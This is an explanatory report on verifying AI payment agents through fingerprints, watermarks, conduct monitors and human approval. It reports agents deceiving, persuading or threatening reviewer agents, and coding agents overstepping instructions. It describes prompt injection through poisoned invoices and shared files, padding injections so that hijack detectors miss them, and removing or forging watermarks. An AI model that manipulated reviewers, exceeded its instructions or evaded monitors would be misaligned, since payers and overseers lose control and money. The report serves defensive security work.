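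One answer can mislead, as Otsuka and colleagues' argument implies. If Claude-Sonnet-5 happened to choose the giraffe, a tester would suspect GPT-5.6-Luna. But the distribution of answers over many attempts is informative, and CAPTA enrols that distribution. It estimates the probability that a model will choose an option as

(times the model chose it + 1) / (number of attempts + number of options).

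Adding 1 prevents an option that the model never chose during enrolment from having a probability of zero. With six animals to choose from, the estimated probability of a giraffe is 21/26, or 81%, for GPT-5.6-Luna and 3/26, or 12%, for Claude-Sonnet-5. A giraffe is therefore seven times as likely to come from GPT-5.6-Luna. For each model, CAPTA multiplies the probabilities of all the answers it receives, treating the answers as independent given the model, and then names the model with the highest product. Nine typical answers will usually outweigh one untypical answer.

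CAPTA identified the correct model out of 25 with an average accuracy of 99.0% after ten questions, and 93.4% for the hardest model. Yan and colleagues then tested seven models in four widely used agents, using the same enrolment data for all four. Average accuracy was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after 30. The weakest combination was Claude-Sonnet-5 in the agent OpenClaw, at 67.1% after ten answers and 96.5% after 30. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, which may have shifted the model's preferences. The harness still affects the result, but much less than it affects a fingerprint made from clicks.

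CAPTA also did fairly well in an open-set test, although this test used the models directly, without an agent's harness. Using 30 questions, with 20 models enrolled and five left out, it detected 89.9% of the unknown models and correctly named 94.7% of the known ones. A stricter threshold raised detection to 94.5% but lowered correct naming to 89.8%.

Variation can even help identify a model. LIDAR's accuracy, averaged over two harnesses, fell from 95.14% to 93.75% when Wang and colleagues removed the standard deviations from its features. In the browser study, the variability of the pauses between actions was one of the strongest clues. So the reason Otsuka and colleagues give is wrong, at least for identifying models.

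No number of questions can distinguish two copies of an agent that run the same model with the same harness, prompt and memory, because their answers come from the same distribution. A fingerprint can therefore support a claim about which model an agent runs, but it cannot replace the agent's key.

Fingerprinting also creates a risk for the firm. Lugoloobi et al. and Yan et al. both present their methods as threats, because a hostile website that knows which model is visiting can choose an attack that works on it. All 28 combinations of agent and model in the CAPTA tests answered the questions. A payments agent that will answer such questions for its bank may answer them for anyone, so the harness should accept these questions only from approved services.

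### Imitation and watermarks

A dishonest provider can make a weaker model imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one, as Zhang, Li and Wang found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026). Wang and colleagues leave testing LIDAR against imitation to future work.

Fingerprints are open to imitation because they contain no secret. A behavioural watermark adds one. The agent's owner uses a secret key to bias some of the agent's choices, and anyone who holds the key can later look for the bias in a log of the agent's actions. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, propose a version called AgentAnchor, which works as follows at each step:

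1. The harness gets from the model a probability P(a) for every available action a.
2. It computes a key for this step from the owner's secret key, an identifier for the session, and a rough classification of what the agent has recently observed.
3. The step key splits the actions into two groups, with g(a) = +1 for one group and −1 for the other. It also determines which group to favour, in a way that encodes the owner's identification number over many steps.
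4. The harness changes the probabilities and picks an action from the new distribution:

new P(a) ∝ P(a) × exp(s × λ × g(a)).

The sign s is +1 or −1, depending on which group the harness should favour, and λ sets the strength of the bias. Rahaman and colleagues cap the change at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.4, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. This cap is loose enough to turn an even choice between the two groups into roughly 91 to 9. They don't claim that a watermarked agent does its job as well as an ordinary one. A firm should therefore apply the watermark only to harmless decisions, such as which record to open first, and not to decisions such as whether to pay.

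To check a log, the verifier recomputes the groups with the secret key and scores how well the recorded actions fit the expected bias. It then repeats the calculation with 1,999 random keys. It attributes the log to an owner only if at most one random key scores as well as the secret key and the evidence points to a single identification number.

Rahaman and colleagues tested AgentAnchor on simulated household tasks and in a simulated online shop. From a single session, the verifier identified the owner in 42 of 50 household logs but only 13 of 30 shopping logs. When it combined sessions in groups of five, it identified the owner every time. In these tests, it never named the wrong owner or attributed an unwatermarked log to anyone.

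They also simulated forgers who had studied as many as 200 watermarked household logs. When each session had a new identifier, the verifier attributed none of 50 forgeries to the owner, although one passed a weaker test for a named owner. When the forgers could reuse identifiers they had already seen, 25 of the 50 succeeded. The bank or another trusted party should therefore issue the session identifier, much as the bank issues a nonce.

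Removing the watermark is easier than forging it. With 30% of the steps deleted, the verifier could not attribute any individual household log, though it still identified the owner in eight of ten groups of five logs. Renaming the actions or removing the session identifier defeated both the individual and grouped checks. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a log came from somebody else.

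AgentAnchor also needs the model's probability for each action, which a firm using a vendor's API may not be able to get. Rahaman and colleagues tested AgentAnchor with only one model, the fairly small gemma-2-9b-it. The verifier must hold the owner's secret key, so a dishonest verifier could forge the watermark. The verifier must also trust the probabilities in the log.

This watermark would also not reveal a swapped model. The harness applies the bias to whatever probabilities it receives, so a cheaper model's output would carry the same mark. The watermark is evidence of who held the key, but for a live payment, a digital signature gives the bank stronger evidence of this from a single request. With the watermark and signing keys on the same machine, the watermark would not be a separate factor. It is more useful in a later dispute, when someone produces a copied log without its signatures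 and the firm has to show whether its own agent took those actions.

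## Watching whether the agent behaves as expected

A fingerprint helps establish which model is answering. Once the service has accepted an agent's identity, a behaviour check compares what the agent is doing with its usual pattern or its assigned task. Of the three kinds of check, only this one can detect when prompt injection has misled a genuine agent into paying a stranger.

To set up a conduct check, the firm or the bank chooses signals to watch, records their usual values for each task, sets a threshold for raising an alarm, and decides what an alarm will trigger.

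### Choosing the signals

| Signal | Usual pattern for the payments agent | What a misled agent might do | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Reads invoices, looks up purchase orders, pays | Opens the contracts folder | The firm |
| Order of calls | Looks up the purchase order before paying | Pays without looking it up | The firm |
| Target | Accounts in the supplier register | Pays an account that appears only in the invoice | The firm; the bank sees only the account |
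| Amount | Equals the purchase order | Pays a sum just under the limit | The firm; the bank sees only the amount |
| Volume | About 30 payments a day | Sends twenty small payments to one account | Both |
| Timing | Pays soon after an invoice arrives | Pays at night with no new invoice | The firm; the bank sees only the hour |

The firm can see much more than the bank, but an intruder on the firm's machine may be able to switch off the firm's check. It therefore makes sense for both the firm and the bank to run a check.

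The origin of each value in a tool call is also a useful signal. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) describe *Agent-Sentry*, a defence that records whether each value came from the user's request, a trusted source such as a contact list, or an untrusted one such as an e-mail. This record can distinguish two payments to the same supplier that otherwise look identical, where one account number came from the supplier register and the other from the text of an invoice. The agent itself reports these origins, so Agent-Sentry does not rely on them alone.

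Attackers can control some signals. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that their simplest detector relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, part of which the attacker writes. When they added 1,200 characters to the injected text, the share of hijacked runs caught fell from 77% to 3% for a second detector and from 68% to zero for a third. They did not test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. The payee's account is a better signal, because a thief who wants the money cannot disguise where it goes.

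### Statistical baselines

The simplest baseline records the average of a signal and how much it normally varies. The check raises an alarm when

|observed value − baseline average| > k × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation and k sets how tolerant the check is. Each task needs its own baseline, because a range wide enough to cover both paying invoices and answering suppliers' questions would let almost anything through.

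*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule in the behavioural layer of its proposed identity scheme for agents. The layer tracks measures such as response time, refusal rate and average trade size. In a hypothetical example, a trading agent's response time has a baseline of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15, and k is 3, so the tolerance is 45 milliseconds. A reading of 280 milliseconds over 30 days exceeds that and triggers an alert to the owner.

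These are mostly measures of performance. Response time might expose a swapped model, which is the layer's purpose, but a payments agent that has been misled can pay a thief as quickly as it pays a supplier. Average payment size comes closer to measuring conduct, but it hides single events. If the agent makes 600 payments of €5,000 in a month, one fraudulent payment of €8,000 raises the average by about €5.

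Ramil and colleagues prove that their check detects a tampered model, assuming the tampering pushes at least one measure past its threshold. They acknowledge that an attacker who keeps every measure within tolerance escapes detection. They suggest tracking more measures and setting tighter limits, though both make false alarms more likely. The observation period involves a similar trade-off, because a short one is noisy and a long one delays detection.

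Other detectors learn from examples of normal and hijacked runs. Abbasi and colleagues trained five of these on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs, and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded runs that includes a banking agent. They scored between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same designs scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the failure came from moving between benchmarks. Some of the high scores came from superficial clues. Searching for five stock attack phrases was enough to find 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs, and no benign run contained them. A vendor's accuracy figure from one benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how well its detector would work on the firm's own agent.

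### Rules drawn from the job

The alternative is to write rules for what the task permits. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for such rules. A rule can, for example, require a person's confirmation before an agent changes sensitive data. For the payments agent, the firm might allow payments only to accounts in the supplier register, never for more than the purchase order, and only once per invoice. These rules work from the first day, and a person can see why the check refused a payment.

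However, somebody has to write the rules, and the agent can do harm wherever the rules leave a gap. Some rules also have to cover several steps, such as a daily limit on the total paid to one account. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that permitted actions can add up to a violation even when nobody is attacking. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checked multi-step rules against recorded attacks and found that the rules' value depends as much on what the log contains as on what the rule language can express. If the payments agent's log doesn't show which invoice each payment was for, no rule can detect that the agent paid the same invoice twice.

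Agent-Sentry combines the two approaches. A classifier first compares the sequence of actions and the origins of their values with past runs. If the result is unclear, a second check allows the action only if its sensitive values are on an approved list and come from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining cases against the user's request. On two benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of benign runs.

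A payments agent would be a hard case for Agent-Sentry, whose threat model excludes ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. Sequeira and Iqbal also built a new test set, partly because the existing benchmarks contain requests that leave sensitive values entirely to untrusted sources. A payments agent does this if it takes the account number from the invoice. The firm should have the harness take the number from the supplier register instead.

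A language model can also do the whole check without training on past runs. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, with which a model reads the user's request and the agent's actions and judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It scored 0.93 on AgentDojo, though Meta had evaluated the prompt on the same benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of harmless ones on AgentDojo, but 31% of harmless runs in AgentDrift. The judge doesn't see what the tools returned, so it reads neither the hidden instructions nor the invoice. If the request was "pay this month's invoices", a payment to a thief may therefore look reasonable.

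### AEGIS

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, the most complete rule-based design, which was built for agents on supercomputers. Many users share such a machine, and an agent can access every project its user can. An attacker can hide instructions in a shared data file that make the agent leak research data inside its ordinary encrypted messages to the language model. Li and colleagues call their method "behavioural attestation". Its signed reports describe what the agent has done, whereas ordinary attestation shows which software is present.

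AEGIS works as follows:

1. It draws up a profile of what the job permits, covering files, network connections, tools, running time and memory, and the flow of data between projects and agents. A user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description.
2. It signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.
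3. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to or sends data over the network, or starts programs. Every second, a collector signs a report of this activity.
4. A central verifier compares the report with the profile. It also looks across agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a file that another reads soon afterwards.
5. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes the agent's credentials.

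Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a real machine: instructions in a shared data file, instructions left by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents leaking data together. AEGIS detected each one in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay depends mainly on how often AEGIS reports, and ranged from 0.05 seconds with ten reports a second to 5 seconds with one every ten seconds. With reports every second, the verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The kernel monitor slowed programs by 24% and 28% in worst-case tests where they only opened or read files.

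The researchers also replayed the attacks in a controlled setting against simpler defences. A data-leak filter, a file audit and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but it missed the compromised tool when the researchers turned off an optional library of known injection phrases. The rules on file locations caught none of the attacks when used alone.

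AEGIS raised no alerts on six legitimate workflows containing 42 actions. With a sample this small, even a false-alarm rate of 7% per action would produce no alerts about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues also designed both the attacks and the profiles, so the tests don't show how AEGIS would handle an attack that whoever wrote the profile had not foreseen. They recommend that a person review the profile wherever security matters most. They also assume that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy.

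The delay matters more for a bank than for a supercomputer. Before AEGIS detected the attacks, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little research data but enough for a password. At a bank, the first forbidden payment may complete the theft, so the bank should hold each payment until the conduct check has finished.

### Four changes in the payments agent's work

A statistical baseline flags every new supplier, and most of these alarms will be false. A rule that checks payments against the supplier register works better if the purchasing department has to enter each supplier and its account number before the first payment, and the agent can't edit the register. The rule then blocks payments to a stranger's account without blocking genuine new suppliers. A check that compares only the supplier's name would miss a familiar supplier with a thief's account number, and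 no check against the register can detect a fake supplier that purchasing has already approved.

Suppose the agent makes an average of 30 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 5. If k is 3, the check raises an alarm above 45 payments, so a normal month-end with 90 payments will set it off. The firm can give month-end its own baseline, with an average of 90, a standard deviation of 10 and an alarm above 120. But an attacker who waits for a typical month-end can then add 30 payments without raising the alarm. The rule that every payment needs its own invoice and purchase order applies however many payments the agent makes.

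After a model update, the agent may answer faster or look up each purchase order twice, and then every invoice will seem unusual although nothing is wrong. New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from their detectors, one detector's false alarms rose from 19% to 66% of harmless runs, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the second detector's rate at 7% or less. Before the updated agent goes live, the firm should run it on old invoices, with payments disabled, and record a new baseline. If the firm instead learns the baseline from live payments, it may record an attack in progress as normal. Rules about payees and amounts can stay the same, because the agent's job hasn't changed.

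Many systems update their baselines continually so that ordinary price rises don't cause alarms, but this can let an attacker make a large change gradually. If an attacker raises a supplier's €8,000 weekly payment by 2% each week, no single increase looks odd, but after 26 weeks the payment is about €13,400. Comparing each payment with a fixed reference, such as the contract price, would expose the change.

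For smaller overpayments, Ramil and colleagues suggest a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations that are individually too small to matter:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − c).

Here xₜ is the latest payment, μ is the fixed reference and c is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose the standard deviation is €300, so a 3σ rule allows an extra €900. An attacker who adds €300 to every payment would never trigger it. With c at €150, however, each of these payments adds €150 to the sum, so without random variation an alarm set at €1,200 would go off on the ninth.

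Researchers have hardly tested defences against attacks that build up slowly across sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for them. One example is memory poisoning, in which an agent stores poisoned text and acts on it weeks later. According to Chu, there may be nothing unusual to detect at either point.

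The harmful payment most likely to look normal is one to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. The account is familiar, the amount matches a purchase order, and the agent pays at the usual time. The checks in this section would not stop it unless the firm also compared invoices with its delivery records.

### Passing a warning to other services

When the alarm goes off, the bank could delay the payment, restrict the agent to suppliers it has paid before, or refuse all its requests. The firm's other banks still don't know about the problem. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* explains that services relying on another organisation's login had no way to receive security updates after the user logged in, although sessions often last for days or weeks.

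The Shared Signals Framework, which AIMS uses for its warnings, fills this gap. A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the messages and says that receivers can use them to reduce the access of "human or robotic users". The OpenID Foundation's list of event types includes a revoked session and a change to the facts stated in a token.

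Suppose the bank's conduct check flags a payment at 10:05, when the agent's certificate is valid until 10:50:

1. The bank holds the payment and signals to the firm that the agent's risk level has changed.
2. The firm passes the signal to its credential issuer and its other banks.
3. The other banks end the agent's sessions, discard its cached tokens, or reduce what it may do.
4. When the agent next asks to renew its certificate, the issuer refuses, or grants one that lasts five minutes and allows only balance enquiries.

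The last step works because Kasselman and colleagues include the agent's "operational state" among the signals an issuer may consider at renewal. They also require a tamper-evident log of each authorization decision, the risk information behind it, and the cause of any revocation, so the firm can find out why its agent lost access.

This chain may have gaps in practice. Kasselman and colleagues don't require services to subscribe to the signals. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for compatible products. It describes uses for revoked sessions and changed credentials, but a product doesn't have to support all of them. The firm should therefore ask each bank whether it also acts on a change in risk level.

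Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If one bank misreads a month-end surge as an attack, the agent could lose access to ten banks at once. A bank that has seen only an unusual pattern should send a risk warning and let someone who has examined the payments decide whether to revoke access.

### Authentication, or monitoring after it?

Checking an agent's conduct can be considered authentication if the agent's identity includes more than its key. Ramil and colleagues define that identity in four layers: the agent's algorithm, its cryptographic key, the authority delegated to it and its behaviour. On this view, an agent that stops behaving like the registered one is no longer the agent the bank agreed to deal with. Conduct can also reveal an impostor. If a thief with a copied key starts paying strangers at three in the morning, the pattern is evidence that someone else is using the key.

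Checking behaviour can be called monitoring because the bank must know which agent is asking before it can choose the right baseline. Kasselman and colleagues place monitoring in a separate layer above authentication and authorization. A misled payments agent is still the firm's agent, so the bank should conclude that the agent ought not to make this payment, rather than that an impostor sent the request.

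In Ramil and colleagues' scheme, checking behaviour works more like monitoring than authentication. Their proof that nobody can impersonate a registered agent relies on signatures and unique identifiers, not behaviour. In their worked example, the owner gets an alert about an unusual response time and then revokes the agent's trading rights.

The second answer is better for anyone counting factors. A key and a conduct check are one authentication factor plus monitoring, even if a vendor sells them as two factors. Monitoring becomes linked to authentication when the issuer uses the agent's recent conduct to decide whether to renew its credential, because a bad finding can then stop the agent from authenticating later.

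## Asking a person to approve risky actions

Step-up approval requires a person to confirm a risky action before it happens. When a conduct check holds a suspicious payment, for example, a person decides whether to release it. If the finance director approves a payment of €60,000, the bank knows that someone with authority over the account accepted it, but her approval doesn't authenticate the agent.

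### Who approves, and how often

Under OAuth, the director can approve once, at the start. She logs in to the bank's authorization server in a browser, reviews the access the agent requests and agrees to it. The agent never handles her password. The server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token after authenticating with its own credentials. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that she log in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey. A passkey is a private key on her phone or laptop that works only with the website it was made for. But this one approval covers every payment the token allows, including payments for invoices she has never seen.

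If she approves each payment instead, she sees the actual payee and amount, but has to answer many more requests. A possible compromise is to set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action individually blocked 60% of these seven, while people who first set rules for four kinds of action blocked 40%.

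The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. They may have welcomed some of those actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Still, a firm that wants a rule to protect it should set a fixed limit, such as "never more than €100,000".

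A second agent or another organisation can also co-sign. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out a rule for releasing a payment that an assistant agent has requested:

release = A and (U or H).

A, U and H stand for valid signatures by the assistant agent, an underwriter who covers the risk for a fee, and the human customer. The agent can't release the money alone, but the customer doesn't have to sign if the underwriter does.

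A co-signer adds little protection if the same party controls both signers. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) treats a transfer as self-authorized when one party controls the agent, the service that approves its requests and the connection to the ledger.

Even a separately controlled agent may give in to the agent making the request. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by instructing agents to persuade, deceive or threaten a reviewing agent into approving flawed proposals. On average, deception raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, persuasion by 19 and threats by 6. Part of the increase arose because these agents could keep trying after a rejection, while agents in the comparison runs could not.

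One defence is to hide the requesting agent's arguments from the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. It still allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

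### A back-channel approval, step by step

The simplest way to ask a person is for the harness to display a confirmation box. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept this as authorization by itself, because the bank would have only the harness's word for the answer. They suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which the authorization server contacts the person directly. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify the procedure. For a payment by the firm's agent, it would work as follows:

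1. Request: the harness authenticates to the bank's authorization server, states what access it wants, and identifies the director with exactly one hint, such as her account number. It can add a short "binding message" for her to see.
2. Acknowledgement: the server checks the request and returns a long random identifier for it, with an expiry time. In the specification's example, this is 120 seconds.
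3. Approval: the server contacts the director's phone. She authenticates there and approves or refuses.
4. Result: the harness asks the server for the outcome at intervals (poll), waits for a notice and then collects it (ping), or receives it directly (push). The firm chooses one of these when it registers the agent.
5. Token: if she approved, the server issues an access token. The identifier then stops working, and under polling or ping only the client that made the request could have used it.

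CIBA suits a shop or a call centre better than an agent. Its binding message is typically a random code that appears on both the till and the customer's phone, so the customer can check that they match. An agent working alone has no till to show the code, and the message is too short for full payment details. The bank would have to define extra fields for the payee, account and amount, which the specification allows. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts CIBA to financial services, with examples such as paying at a fuel pump.

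CIBA's defence against unwanted requests also depends on the person being present. The server can require a secret "user code", which the client must request from the person each time and must not store. An agent that finds an urgent invoice at night may therefore have nobody to ask for the code. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task and that this may need further specification.

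### The Agent Authenticator

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, combines the agent's key and the person's approval in one procedure. It is still only a design, with informal arguments for its security and no measurements of speed or ease of use.

The design treats the model and every program it starts as untrusted. The harness, which Ganesan calls the runtime, launches the agent and controls its network connections. The authenticator is a separate program with its own privileges. It keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, checks each request and decides whether to sign. The agent has a different key for each service, so its key for the bank is useless anywhere else.

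Not every machine has secure hardware, so the authenticator reports one of four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the keys are | What an intruder on the host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | Copy the keys |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud identity | Possibly copy or misuse the credentials |
| AL2 | In dedicated hardware, such as a TPM | Possibly get the hardware to sign, but not copy the keys |
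| AL3 | In protected hardware that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime | Very little, unless the hardware has a flaw |

The bank can then require, for example, AL2 and a person's approval for large payments, without having to understand every manufacturer's attestation format.

The agent can't use its key until a person has signed a mandate. The mandate identifies the agent's key, the authenticator and the minimum assurance level. It lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and the actions that need fresh approval. It also sets an expiry date and specifies whether the agent may delegate. If the agent does delegate, the second agent's mandate must be narrower than its own.

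The director signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. When she logs in to a website, her passkey signs a random challenge from the site. Ganesan replaces that challenge with the mandate's hash, so existing passkeys can sign mandates.

Passkeys resist phishing because the browser, not the user, determines which website is requesting a signature. In Ganesan's design, the runtime does this by reading the destination from the live encrypted connection. Suppose a poisoned invoice leads the model to "confirm the payment" at a fake bank site. The authenticator has no key for that site, and the real bank would reject any signature made for the fake site. This check doesn't help if the invoice leads the model to pay a thief through the real bank.

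### One payment of €60,000

Suppose the mandate lets the payments agent pay suppliers through the bank until 31 December, but requires fresh approval for any payment above €10,000. A €60,000 invoice arrives for a new metal press.

1. The model requests the payment tool and supplies the payee, account, amount and invoice number.
2. The runtime connects to the bank, reads the bank's address from the connection and receives a fresh challenge.
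3. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits this bank and this action, that it has not expired, and that the assurance level is still high enough. The amount is above €10,000, so it needs the director.
4. The authenticator sends a summary to her phone. It might show that the payments agent wants to pay €60,000 to Brandt Pressen, account ending 4417, for invoice 2291. She unlocks her passkey, which signs a hash of the full request.
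5. The authenticator signs the same request with the agent's key and attaches her signature.
6. The bank checks both signatures and every field, and only then issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key.

The signed fields prevent different kinds of reuse:

| Signed field | In this payment | Reuse that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Service and address | The firm's bank | Presenting the approval to another service |
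| Challenge | A value the bank accepts once | Sending the same approval again |
| Counter | One higher than last time | Continued use of a copied agent key |
| Action | Payee, account, amount and invoice | Changing the account or the amount |
| Mandate hash | The mandate the director signed | Substituting a more generous mandate |
| Approval flag | A person approved this action | Passing off a routine request as an approved one |

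If a thief changes the account to one ending 9903, the hash changes and the director's signature no longer matches. This works only if the action field contains the account number. If the field recorded only "supplier payment", the thief could redirect the money without changing the hash.

The access token needs similar limits. Its proof of possession doesn't cover the body of a request, so a token valid for payments in general could authorize a different amount. The bank should restrict the token to this payee, account and amount, and accept it only once.

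The director also depends on her phone to display what she is signing, because her passkey signs a hash, which she can't read. If the software on the phone showed one account and hashed another, her signature would be valid for a payment she never saw. The phone should therefore compute the hash from the same data it displays.

### How carefully people review requests

Recent studies suggest that approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, is a serious problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more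 requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These results may overstate the automated check's advantage, because Anthropic used them to justify making the check its default and the testers had no code of their own to protect. But the gap between the testers and the check is very large. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

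Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they were more careful when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

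Many people stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge.

The usual remedy is to ask less often, and Ganesan's mandate limits approval requests to listed actions. Anthropic's experiment suggests that asking less often would help but wouldn't be enough, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A director who approves two large payments a week may be more careful than a tester clicking through dozens of commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons other than danger.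 None of these studies tested finance staff approving real payments.

### Accurate summaries that mislead

An approval request can be accurate in every detail and still not show why the action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

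Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
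| The same facts, with a sentence linking the earlier steps to this one | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably in part because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe. A finance director might see one false payment in a thousand, so she has much less reason to look closely.

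For the €60,000 payment, the most useful detail to add would be the source of the account number. If the screen shows that it came from the invoice and differs from the one in the supplier register, the director can quickly see the problem. This fits the findings of *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people worked with compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and took little effort to verify.

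The extra facts must come from a trusted record and not from the agent, because a misled agent could write a reassuring summary. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which data went into each file. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The violations it missed would have reached the person without the warning, and people may be less careful when a familiar screen shows no warning.

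### Delay and machine speed

The director may be asleep when a request arrives. If the request expires unanswered, the bank should refuse the payment. The harness should also limit how often the agent can ask again, since repeated requests can wear people down, as they do in human logins. Waiting until morning is usually fine for paying a supplier, but approval may come too late when an agent has to buy something at a price valid for ten seconds.

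*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that human review reduces speed and scale, and suggests a cooling-off period before transactions clear. The agent could submit the payment immediately, and the director could cancel it until, say, five o'clock. This removes the delay in placing an order, but it treats silence as consent, so a fraudulent payment would go through if the director were on holiday.

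Otsuka and colleagues object that approval through CIBA cannot keep up with autonomous agents. Whether this matters depends on how many actions need approval. At 33 seconds each, the payments agent's 30 payments a day would take about 17 minutes to review, but an agent making 2,000 purchases an hour would create more than 18 hours of review every hour.

Ganesan proposes that the authenticator sign routine actions based on the mandate alone and ask a person only about the listed exceptions. An attacker could still split a theft into payments just below the limit. Ganesan's mandate doesn't include a running total of payments, so the bank should keep one for each payee and one for the agent as a whole, and ask for approval when either gets too high.

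## Combining the checks into one decision

Suppose the payments agent asks the bank to pay €8,000. Its signature is valid and its software passed attestation 40 minutes ago, but a conduct check has just raised an alarm. The bank needs a rule for combining these results into one decision. It also needs to know that all the results describe the same agent and are recent enough to use.

### When each check runs

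How often to run a check depends on how long it takes and how quickly the thing it checks can change. In the simulation by Nguyen and Husain, checking a request's signature and certificate took about 0.15 milliseconds, and checking and logging a tool call took about 0.02 milliseconds, so a service can do both every time. A TPM report can take half a second, a fingerprint may need ten or more questions, and a finance director may not answer until the next morning.

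The periods in this table are illustrative:

| Check | When it runs | How long the result stays valid | What ends it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | When the issuer grants or renews the certificate, and again before a payment | Until the next renewal, at most an hour; for a payment, that payment only | A restart, an update or a risk warning |
| Key | On every request | That request only | Revocation |
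| Fingerprint | Weekly, and when the vendor announces a change | A week | A new model, harness or prompt |
| Conduct | On every request, with running totals | That request only; the totals carry over | A change in the agent's task |
| Person's approval | For the actions that the mandate lists | One action, until the approval expires | Any change to the action |

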